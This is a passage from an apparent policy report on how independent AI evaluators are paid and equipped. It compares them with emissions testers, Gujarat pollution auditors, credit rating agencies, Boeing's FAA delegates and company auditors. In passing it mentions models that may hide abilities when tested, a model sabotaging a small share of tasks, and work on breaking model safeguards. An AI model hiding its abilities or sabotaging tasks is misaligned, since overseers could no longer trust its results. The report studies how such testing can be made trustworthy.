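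According to Reuters, the companies fear that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. They have discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from being embedded at two developers at once. The bar seems reasonable for individuals, but an organisation that could work with only one developer would depend completely on that developer. Having employees watch could do more damage, because staff who have doubts about a model may not mention them in front of a colleague.

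The security concern also has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March 2026, and in May tried to reach internal data through a system that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it increased its spending on security. It already used six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). Developers can reasonably insist on such precautions before they share a model, but the precautions don't require control over the evaluator's conclusions.

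The largest cost to the developer is delay. On the assumptions used earlier for Anthropic, launching a week late costs about $260 million in revenue, so a developer has a strong reason to set a short deadline or launch before the evaluator finishes. Embedding evaluators in the company could reduce this pressure, because they can start months before the launch.

### Pay and shared circles

METR wants to hire people who could otherwise work for the developers it evaluates, and it says rapidly rising pay for such people limits its recruitment. At $350,000 a person, a $5 million budget covers about 14 people, with nothing left for other costs. Like grantmakers and government testers, some evaluators may want to work for a developer later, and no rule about METR's own income removes that incentive.

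Miranda Bogen and two colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, made a broader criticism in September 2026. As quoted by Kalkar and colleagues, they see "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, who often share friends, professional networks and assumptions about which risks matter, and they warn of an intellectual "monoculture".

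Examples are easy to find. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Cotra used to work for Open Philanthropy. METR's staff page now also lists Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the OpenAI inquiry for Redwood.

These ties could make evaluators gentler with people they like, or stricter, because many people in these circles believe that advanced AI might kill everyone. The ties have a clearer effect on what evaluators look for. A group that worries mainly about loss of control will design tests for that, and may overlook a model that gives bad medical advice or treats job applicants unfairly. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to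 do the most good with limited resources and has strongly influenced AI safety.

Hiring evaluators from outside these circles brings different problems. Accenture knows how ordinary businesses use AI and has fewer social ties to the field than METR, but much closer commercial ties to Anthropic. A developer could reduce both kinds of bias by giving one evaluator of each kind the same access and letting each publish without seeing the other's draft.

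### Minimum terms

AEF-1, a voluntary standard from a group of outside evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. The conditions cover access to the system, adequate resources, freedom to choose and carry out the analysis, and disclosure of the terms and results. METR's November assessment of Anthropic did well on access and was open about the redactions, but METR could publish little of its best evidence. FrontierMath's main failure, in December 2024, was in disclosure, since even some of the people writing the problems didn't know who was paying.

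Kalkar and colleagues propose several ways to protect secrets without letting the developer decide what counts as a secret. The evaluator would record its plan and the evidence it needs before testing starts. If the developer refused to share something, a neutral arbitrator would decide whether it must. The full report would go to the developer and an oversight body, and the public would get a structured statement of the scope, result and limitations. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding information.

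The last proposal is the easiest to adopt now because an evaluator can do it alone. The arbitrator and the oversight body would need either the developers' agreement or a law.

An evaluator can also refuse to work on terms worse than AEF-1's. That would work if every credible evaluator did the same, but a developer can hire someone less demanding or, until a law requires independent evaluation, hire no one. METR probably won better terms than newer evaluators because Anthropic wanted its reputation. In 2024 METR was still saying that it hadn't meant to claim to audit anyone or to provide meaningful oversight. A new evaluator may have to give a developer the right to approve its reports in order to build a reputation.

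## Compute, model access and shared tools given in kind

Most people who test AI models apply for free credits, borrow chips from a university and use software written by others, without ever signing an agreement with a developer. An evaluator needs computing power, access to a model and working software, and money buys only some of these. Anyone can rent chips by the hour and pay for a public model's answers, but developers don't sell access to the internal workings of their closed models.

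The kind of access determines which questions evaluators can answer. An evaluator who can only send queries can count how often a model helps with a hacking request. If the model refuses or fails, they may not be able to tell whether it lacked the ability or hid it. To find out, they might fine-tune the model (train it slightly further) or examine its internal signals while it runs.

### What $1,000 of credit buys

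Anthropic and OpenAI give safety researchers credits for their APIs, which let software send requests to a model. The terms below come from Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* and OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | What it makes difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1,000, rarely more | Up to $1,000 | Long agent tests and repeated runs |
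| Decisions | Monthly, with no reasons for rejections | Quarterly, then 4–6 weeks to receive the credits | Testing a model soon after its release |
| Expiry | None stated | One year, with no extension | Comparing a model with its successors |
| Models | Public models, no fine-tuning | Public models | Tests before launch |
| Location | Countries where Claude is available | Countries where the API is supported | Work by researchers elsewhere |
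| Usage policy | Applies in full | Applies in full | Attacks on the model's safeguards |

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's $40,000 paid for 21,730 task attempts, according to Hugging Face, or about $1.84 each. At that price, $1,000 buys about 540 attempts. If a model sabotages one task in a thousand, as in the earlier example, there is about a 42% chance of catching it in 540 attempts. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 attempts and cost about $5,500.

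Harder tests cost much more. PaperBench, which asks an agent to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 per run. Many groups couldn't afford this, so OpenAI made a cheaper version that doesn't execute the agent's code.

Researchers design studies around the price of access to commercial models. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) limited its tests of commercial agents to 200 questions and did its main analysis on an open model. *FutureSim* (2026) tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through subscriptions at about $220 a month, because paying per token might have cost ten times as much.

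Anthropic's usage policy may be a bigger obstacle than the amount of access it gives. A researcher who studies how to break a model's safeguards has to send requests that the policy forbids, and Anthropic warns that it will act against accounts that send too many. It can exempt people who already work closely with one of its employees. Others can apply to its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who find ways around the safeguards. Some tests may therefore be open only to researchers who already work with someone at Anthropic.

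OpenAI lets researchers appeal after it suspends them. The risk of suspension is an old complaint. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which covers models from the GPT-4 period, warned that people could lose their accounts while doing good-faith research.

Adan and colleagues found that none of the programmes they examined renews automatically. They also found no published rules on what recipients of commercial credits may publish, though OpenAI refers applicants to a sharing and publication policy. A researcher who changes university can't transfer unused OpenAI credits and has to apply again, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

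Developers are more generous to scientists who use their models than to those who test them. Anthropic has offered up to $20,000 a month in credits for scientific research (The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program*), and recipients have to take part in its surveys and interviews. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academics free use of its advanced models through 2027 (Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026)). Publicity may be one reason for the difference, since a scientific discovery made with Claude is good publicity and the discovery of a dangerous flaw in it may not be. Anthropic's safety programme also sometimes gets thousands of applications in a week, which is another reason to keep its awards small.

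Evaluators who test models before release, such as METR, which receives free tokens, get better access but still face limits. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that several testers often share one capped connection, so they can't finish large evaluations in time. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give this access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

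### Nvidia's $250 million of computing power

In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British AI safety researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million, spread evenly over five years. The computing power will come through UK cloud companies that use Nvidia's chips, according to *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026). Most of it is for the wider safety community, with a share for Imperial College London and for projects led by Oxford and University College London. When Nvidia announced this, it had not chosen the cloud companies or agreed prices with them.

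The amount of computing that $50 million buys depends heavily on the hourly price. At $2.50 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, the rate Hugging Face uses, it would keep about 2,300 chips running all year, and at $5 an hour, half as many. Either would be a big improvement for university groups, and $50 million is nearly nine times what even a fully funded CAISI would spend on computing each year.

Researchers can use these chips to run open-weight models, retrain them and study their internal workings. They can't run a closed model unless its developer gives them the weights, the numbers that define it. Open-weight models partly make up for this, because those in UK AISI's cyber tests were only months behind closed ones. But someone deciding this month whether to release a new closed model needs tests of that model.

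Nvidia benefits too. Dina notes that Nvidia is paying for access to computing that its own partners sell and that runs on its own chips. The research will also use Nvidia's OpenShell software and Sentry reference design, so some of the results should help Nvidia improve its products. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the computing would go to testing the safety of AI agents (The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026)). This testing is useful, and Nvidia would presumably want to know if OpenShell failed, but it would have less reason to support a study of whether governments should limit chip sales. Universities will also have to find money for researchers' salaries elsewhere, since Nvidia is giving no cash.

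### Who designs a test and who runs it

Adan and colleagues separate authority over a test's design (what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score the answers) from authority over the infrastructure it runs on.

A November 2026 study looked for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. It assessed 47 of more than 200 candidates in detail and kept 12, and three researchers coded each one from public documents. It also recorded what ten government institutes did in three joint testing exercises.

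In the two projects that Adan and colleagues rated highly independent, the teams controlled both the design and the infrastructure. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a Hewlett Foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of chip time for its speech recognition study. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of labelled tweets, with their own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Lelapa AI, a South African company, also designed its own work, but it relied on free credits that Microsoft could withdraw, and Adan and colleagues rated it only partly independent.

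However, neither of the two highly independent projects had to test a closed model. Sunbird trained its own models, and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing ones. All three projects that used OpenAI credits were only partly independent. A grant would have let those teams pay for their own queries, but OpenAI could still have closed their accounts. The study is therefore better evidence for using open models than for replacing credits with cash.

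Kenya's institute had more say over the design of the July 2025 joint exercise than over the one in February, but the published reports don't record it running a model in either. In February it checked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In July it wrote the fraud and phishing tasks described earlier, which Singapore ran on its own platform. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the July exercise's design without leading it, only Kenya's has no recorded model runs.

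This division of labour may have made errors harder to fix. In July the automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often on answers in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice the Kiswahili errors, but Singapore controlled the scoring.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that published reports may describe the leading institutes' work more fully than everyone else's, and that Kenya may have chosen its role. The twelve projects they studied are not a representative sample, and two of the joint exercises appear in both halves of the study. They recommend giving every participant in a joint exercise direct access to the models and at least one part to lead. This looks easy to try because the main multilingual tests in February used two open-weight models, which Kenya could have run without any developer's permission.

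### Software and test sets that many groups share

UK AISI released Inspect, a free program for writing and running evaluations, in May 2024. It runs the same test on different companies' models, gives agents a closed environment to work in, records each step and scores the result. The institute develops it with Meridian Labs, which is separate from the Meridian Institute that ran the developers' AI Safety Fund. METR had built a similar program, Vivaria, and later started moving to Inspect. UK AISI, the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute set up a public collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, and outside contributors add to it.

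The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University in Boston, runs large open-weight models on shared computers. Researchers send it experiments that read or change a model's internal signals, so they don't need chips of their own. The US National Science Foundation gave it a $9 million grant, which will run out.

Other groups share their results. *Messier* (2026) released about $10,000 worth of agent evaluations so that researchers with less money wouldn't have to repeat them.

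These tools need regular repairs. Old tests stop working when developers change their APIs. Other tests are faulty. Hugging Face reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a customer-service test. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard had to remove one of its agent set-ups after finding leaked data, and then stopped evaluating new models while it worked on reliability. Public test sets also become less reliable as agents learn to search the web, where they may find the published answers.

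Some tests can't safely be public. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Publishing the test would reveal those flaws to attackers. Each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against governments.

### Why maintenance gets less money

Maintenance usually costs little compared with its value. If 100 groups use a program that one engineer maintains for $350,000 a year, each group's share is $3,500, less than three days of the engineer's pay. But the public-good problem applies here too, since groups can use the program without paying.

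Funders also find new projects easier to choose than maintenance. A new test set brings a launch and a paper that they can mention in an annual report, while good maintenance mostly prevents problems, which leaves little to report. Academics get more credit for inventing a test than for fixing someone else's. Maintenance also has to be paid for as long as people use the tool, whereas a new project can end when its grant does.

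### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts traffic between computers, and by 2014 a large share of the world's websites relied on it. That April, researchers disclosed a flaw called Heartbleed. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message, state its length and ask for it back, but it didn't check the stated length. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive other data from the computer's memory, which might include passwords and encryption keys. The flaw had been in released versions for two years.

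OpenSSL had one full-time developer. After the disclosure, Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that handled the project's money, wrote that the foundation usually received about $2,000 a year in donations and that the project needed at least half a dozen full-time people. The foundation earned more from contracts, but never as much as $1 million a year. Those clients paid mostly for work they needed themselves, and nobody paid for a thorough review of the shared code.

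Within three weeks of Heartbleed's disclosure, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, and the project began to review its code more carefully and plan its releases. In a 2020 paper, James Walden compared OpenSSL's development before and after Heartbleed and found that the project's practices had improved substantially. Funding and attention increased at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

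OpenSSL kept a paid team, partly by selling support contracts to companies. The Open Source Security Foundation replaced the initiative in 2020. Many other projects remained short of help. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program. The person who hid it had spent more than two years winning the trust of the program's only maintainer, an overworked volunteer.

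A serious fault in Inspect could affect many evaluators at once. A scoring error might make every model look safer than it is, and groups that used Inspect to check each other's work might not notice. Inspect is in a much better position than OpenSSL was in 2014, because UK AISI uses it and pays people to maintain it. If the institute lost interest, other users would have the right to continue the code but might not have the engineers to do so. Following the 2014 model, a dozen developers paying $100,000 a year each could fund three engineers, though the money would have to continue after the first three years.

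## Other industries where the inspected firm chooses and pays the inspector

The practice of AI developers paying their evaluators is too new to show whether payment makes evaluators lenient. Other industries have used the same arrangement for decades, and in some of them researchers have checked whether paid inspectors' reports were accurate.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an inspector cares only about money and has found a serious fault. If they approve the client anyway, that is a false pass. They will report the fault only if

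p × L > q × B

- p is the chance that someone discovers the false pass and can prove it.
- L is what the inspector would then lose, such as a licence, a fine or other clients' trust.
- q is how much an honest fail raises the chance that the client goes elsewhere.
- B is the future profit the inspector expects from that client.

Garages in New York State test cars for emissions and also repair them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners were 11% less likely to come back the next year if the garage had failed their car. Servicing and repairing a typical car, a 2006 Jeep, cost about $2,200 a year, and roughly half of that was gross profit. If the 11% means percentage points, and the owner would have taken a full year's work to that garage, the expected loss from failing the car, q × B, is 0.11 × $1,100, or $121. The test brought in only $11 or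 $27.

Suppose that losing its licence would cost the garage $200,000. Honesty would then be more profitable than cheating only if each false pass carried at least a 0.06% chance of losing the licence, or about 1.2% a year for a garage that falsely passes 20 cars annually. In 2010 New York revoked 66 licences, equal to about 0.6% of the garages in the study. Garages that cheated presumably faced a higher risk than that average, but cheating still looks worth the risk for many of them.

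This calculation leaves out the repair work a garage might get by failing a car. Bennett and colleagues think this gain is small, because the owner can have the car retested elsewhere and get a one-year waiver after spending $450 on repairs.

### Garages that compete for drivers

If garages pass cars to keep customers, they should be more lenient when a rival is nearby. Bennett and colleagues tested this with 28 million inspections at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. After allowing for each car's age, model, mileage and location, every additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, each additional garage turned roughly one in 80 failures into a pass.

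Nobody assigned garages to locations at random, so busy areas might differ in other ways. The details of the results make that explanation less likely:

- Nearby competition had no detectable effect on garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles.
- It had a much larger effect on cars built before 2001, whose tests are easier to manipulate.
- It had almost no effect on luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around.
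- New garages, which needed customers most, responded more strongly than established ones.

The effect of one more competitor is small, but it accounts for only part of the cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. New York fixed the price of a test, so a fixed fee isn't enough to prevent fraud if the customer can still choose the inspector.

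Competition doesn't always have this effect. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response. The second condition probably doesn't apply to emissions testing, since letting a polluting car pass is unlikely to provoke much emotion.

### The Gujarat experiment

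The strongest evidence comes from India, because researchers there changed the payment rules at random. Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the state of Gujarat had been required by a court to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to divide 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. The other had new rules for two years:

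1. Each factory got a randomly chosen auditor and couldn't pick another.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Factories in the old system paid 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000.
3. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

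Random assignment removes most of q, because a factory can't replace an auditor who fails it. Re-inspection raises p. An auditor who has already agreed to report a pass can also save money by not taking the measurements. The inequality leaves out this problem, which the higher fee addresses.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers had the colleges re-measure pollution in both groups. Many auditors had reported particulate (soot and dust) levels suspiciously close to the legal limit but within it, at 75% to 100% of the limit.

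| Particulate readings just below the limit | Auditors' reports | Re-inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors choosing to join the new system can't explain the improvement.

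The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants, which slightly overstates the result for air, because Duflo and colleagues found a clear fall only in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

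The experiment can't show how much of this came from payment, because the researchers introduced the changes together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered by itself, but they didn't randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings.

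### Bond ratings after 1974

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for these grades. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the four-year gap to study the effect of issuer-pays, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was limited to bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where S&P or the issuer had most to gain. A summary of the study (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) puts the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the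 issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved it $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

In the 1970s, issuer-pays seems to have pushed ratings up without making them useless. *The impact of issuer pay on corporate bond rating properties* finds that after the switch, agencies paid by issuers became relatively better and quicker at predicting defaults. One possible reason is that companies share more private information with an agency they have hired. Both studies could be right, since higher ratings could be more accurate if S&P had been too harsh when it knew less.

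### Credit ratings before 2008

By the 2000s the agencies were earning a lot of money from rating a different product, securities made from home loans. Banks bundled thousands of loans, divided the bundle into slices, and sold each slice as a security. Many investors could buy only highly rated securities, so a bank needed the top rating, AAA, on as much of the bundle as possible.

Three features of this market made lenient ratings more profitable than they had been for ordinary bonds. First, a few banks supplied much of the business. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported in 2008 that 12 banks had arranged about 80% of the mortgage deals in its sample. Second, the banks could adjust a bundle until an agency's computer model gave the rating they wanted. Third, a bank could get preliminary opinions from several agencies and pay only the ones it used. A 2008 settlement with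 New York's attorney general required the agencies to charge for these early reviews.

This kind of shopping inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies has a 20% chance of mistakenly giving a bad security a top rating. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, so a bank that can choose among the three will get a top rating for a bad security about half the time.

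The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. The commission blamed pressure from the banks that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share, flawed models, too few staff and weak public oversight. The models had badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

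There is some evidence that commercial pressure added to the errors in the models. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of an agency where one team rated new deals and another monitored them afterwards. The monitoring team, which was less involved in winning deals, made more accurate judgements.

But removing the fee would not have fixed everything. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, from stories.finance, looks at S&P between July 2007 and June 2009, when banks had almost stopped issuing subprime securities and there were no new fees to win. S&P still kept many mistaken ratings. This is a good argument against blaming payment alone, but payment may still have contributed, because an agency that gave a high rating to win a fee may be slow to admit the mistake later.

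### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's engineers to approve work on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays their salaries. It can pressure them by holding back a promotion or making work unpleasant, even though they have no outside clients to lose.

Boeing was in a hurry to finish the 737 MAX because it was losing sales to Airbus. It also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new plane without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required that training.

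The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down if a single sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, but some of the FAA specialists who had assessed the weaker version never learned of the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

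Investigators for a House of Representatives committee found that at least one engineer authorised to act for the FAA knew about the ten-second result, but that nobody had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised engineers who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

Inquiries also blamed Boeing's reliance on a single sensor, its assumptions about pilots, an understaffed FAA office, and a review so fragmented that no one assessed the software as a whole. Paying the engineers from an independent fund would have reduced the pressure on them, but the FAA also needed a reliable way to learn that the software had changed. A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each authorised engineer and penalises managers who interfere with them, but manufacturers still pay the engineers' salaries.

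### Accounting's bans and rotation

Company auditing is probably the largest market for client-paid inspection. POGO's *Accounting’s Big Lie* points out that a big company can pay its auditor tens of millions of dollars a year and can fire it. Auditors used to have even more to lose, because they also sold advice to the same clients. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed at the end of 2001, after Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt.

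The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, which reduced the income an auditor could lose by displeasing a client. It also moved the choice of auditor from the managers whose figures are checked to a committee of independent directors, and it created a regulator, funded by a compulsory fee, to inspect audits. Because these changes came together, the effect of the ban alone is hard to measure.

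Research on consulting fees had already produced conflicting results. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors with larger consulting fees were just as willing to warn that a struggling client might not survive. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that paid their auditors larger consulting fees. The ban was still sensible because a company can buy advice from someone else, but it doesn't change the auditor's wish to keep the audit.

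Rotation limits how long an auditor can keep a client, which also lowers B. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation of audit firms when Congress was writing Sarbanes-Oxley. The final law required only the partner in charge of an audit to rotate after five years. Since 2016, the European Union has required most listed companies to change audit firms, usually after ten years, though countries can allow longer.

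New auditors know less about the company, which may cancel out some of the benefit of rotation. In Italy, which has required rotation since the 1970s, Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of auditor than in later years. Gujarat already had a three-year limit before the experiment, and auditors still falsified almost a third of their readings. A new auditor also wants to please the client, or at least to be known among other clients as easy to work with.

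### Assignment and re-inspection after the experiments

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015. Software now assigns the auditor, so neither the factory nor an official can choose one. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the regulator had still not introduced on-site re-inspection four years later. No official gave a reason, but 3ie suggests that a shortage of money and staff, or resistance from existing auditors, may explain it. Two other states considered the model but made no changes.

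Gujarat may have lost much of the benefit by leaving out re-inspection, because inspectors can take bribes more safely without it. The 80% reduction in false reports came from the full package in the experiment, and the version Gujarat adopted may have reduced them less.

Under rules India issued in August 2025, environmental auditors nationwide will be assigned at random and can't audit projects in which they have a financial interest, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The *Corporate Affairs Bulletin* notes that the rules leave the fees and the method of assignment to later guidelines. At the end of December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting an agency for the scheme.

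The United States came close to assigning credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a plan by Senator Al Franken, which covered securities built from bundles of loans:

1. A bank that wanted a first rating for a new security would apply to a board overseen by the SEC.
2. The board would choose a qualified agency, at random or by a formula that could take past accuracy into account.
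3. The bank would pay a reasonable fee to the agency the board had chosen.
4. The bank could then buy more ratings elsewhere, but investors would be able to compare them with the assigned one.

The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced this plan with a study. SEC staff published their report in December 2012, and the commission held a public discussion the next year but never adopted the plan. Critics argued that investors might treat an assigned rating as a government endorsement, and that weak agencies would get work without earning it. The second objection is serious if assignment is purely random. Linking assignments to past accuracy would answer it, but defaults on good bonds are rare, so the board might need many years to tell whether an agency's record reflected skill or luck.

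### When client-paid inspectors stay honest

Many client-paid inspectors do honest work. Reputation can keep them strict because a false pass for one client can lose them all the others. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that company auditors were stricter with the clients that paid them most. Among financially troubled companies, auditors were more likely to warn that a larger client might not survive. Larger clients also had smaller accruals, the accounting estimates that managers can use to inflate reported profits.

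The likely explanation is that B rises with the size of the client, but L rises faster. When a large company fails, its investors can sue the auditor for enormous sums, and newspapers name the auditor. Andersen's case shows how large L can be. The firm had about 85,000 staff and stopped auditing public companies within a year of Enron's bankruptcy. But a large L doesn't always deter an auditor. Andersen had a valuable reputation to protect and approved Enron's accounts anyway. The people who deal with one client may care more about keeping that client than about a small risk to the whole firm.

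Before 2008, rating agencies had less to fear from lawsuits because US courts often treated ratings as opinions protected as free speech. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government claims over its mortgage ratings, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017. Both settlements came roughly a decade after the ratings, too late to influence people who had already earned their bonuses and left.

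The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2020) argues that the issuer-pays model has nevertheless produced consistent, useful ratings, and asks whether it could also be used to certify the safety of new products. The claim about ratings is fairly strong for ordinary corporate bonds, because investors can see which companies default and the agencies have long records to defend.

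Competition can weaken or strengthen this effect, depending on whether it comes from banks or from other rating agencies. Ahmed (2014), in *Competition in lending and credit ratings*, found that ratings became more informative after a 1994 law made it easier for banks to lend across state lines. Good borrowers could now turn to a bank if vague ratings made bonds too expensive, so the agencies had to give clearer ratings to keep their business. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn's finding that ratings rose when a third agency entered the market.

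### How AI evaluation compares

AI evaluation has even fewer clients than the mortgage market had. The owners of the $300 million testing company described earlier would lose about $50 million if one of its six customers left. If failing a developer's model makes the developer 30 percentage points more likely to leave, an honest failing report costs the owners $15 million on average. Even if discovery of a false pass would destroy the company, honesty is more profitable only if the chance of discovery is above 5%. The equivalent threshold for the New York garage was 0.06%. The 30 points are a guess, but an evaluator with a few large customers needs much closer supervision than a garage with hundreds of small ones.

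Public scrutiny may provide some of that supervision for leading AI models. Journalists and rival developers read reports on these models closely, as investors read large companies' accounts. By contrast, nobody outside the state government studies a single car's emissions test.

Random assignment would also be harder in AI because there are so few evaluators. Gujarat had dozens of auditors who could all take the same measurements. Only a handful of groups can test whether a model might help make a biological weapon, and a different handful can test whether it would resist human control. A scheme would have to assign evaluators at random within each speciality, and some specialities might have only one or two qualified groups.

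AI evaluators have no agreed pass mark either. A factory in Gujarat broke the rules if its particulates exceeded 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so a second reading could show that the first was false. Kalkar and colleagues note that US governments haven't settled or harmonised the criteria that AI systems would have to meet. Two competent evaluators could therefore disagree about whether the same evidence shows that a model is safe, which makes a false pass hard to prove and keeps p low. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could punish an evaluator who invented or hid results, but until standards are clearer it would struggle to punish one who judged the evidence too leniently.

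Ownership can also bias an inspector, even if the payment rules are sound. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) found in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* that Moody's gave relatively favourable ratings to companies in which its two largest shareholders had important investments. An AI testing company can share investors with a developer, as Goodfire does with Anthropic. Assigning evaluators at random without checking who owns them could therefore leave a large conflict of interest in place.

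AI models also change much faster than bonds or factories. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, while the typical re-inspection in Gujarat took place ten days after the audit. An AI developer could make re-inspection possible by keeping an exact copy of the version the evaluator tested. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to that version and should be reviewed again after an update. The FAA's specialists needed such a rule in 2016, when Boeing made MCAS more powerful after they had assessed it.

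## Other industries financed by levies, user fees or joint industry bodies

A law can make every firm in an industry pay for inspection without letting any of them choose the inspector. Drug makers, nuclear operators and listed companies in the US pay this way, and other industries have set up joint bodies without a law requiring them. When a firm can't choose its inspector, it can't punish a strict one by taking its business elsewhere. But the firms that pay may still influence the inspector's budget, what it can be spent on and how fast the inspector has to work.

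### Drug companies and the FDA

From 1985 to 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took an average of 31.3 months to approve a new drug, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*. Under that act, known as PDUFA, companies pay fees and the FDA promises faster reviews. The system works roughly like this:

1. Every five years the FDA negotiates fees and performance goals with the industry, and Congress votes on a new law.
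2. Each year the FDA calculates the total to collect from a formula in the law. It aims to raise 20% from applications and 80% from annual charges on drugs already on sale. For 2027, a full application costs $4,600,753 and the annual charge is $416,857 per product, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*.
3. The FDA collects the money and spends it on drug reviews. The fees are pooled, so a company doesn't pay for its own reviewers.
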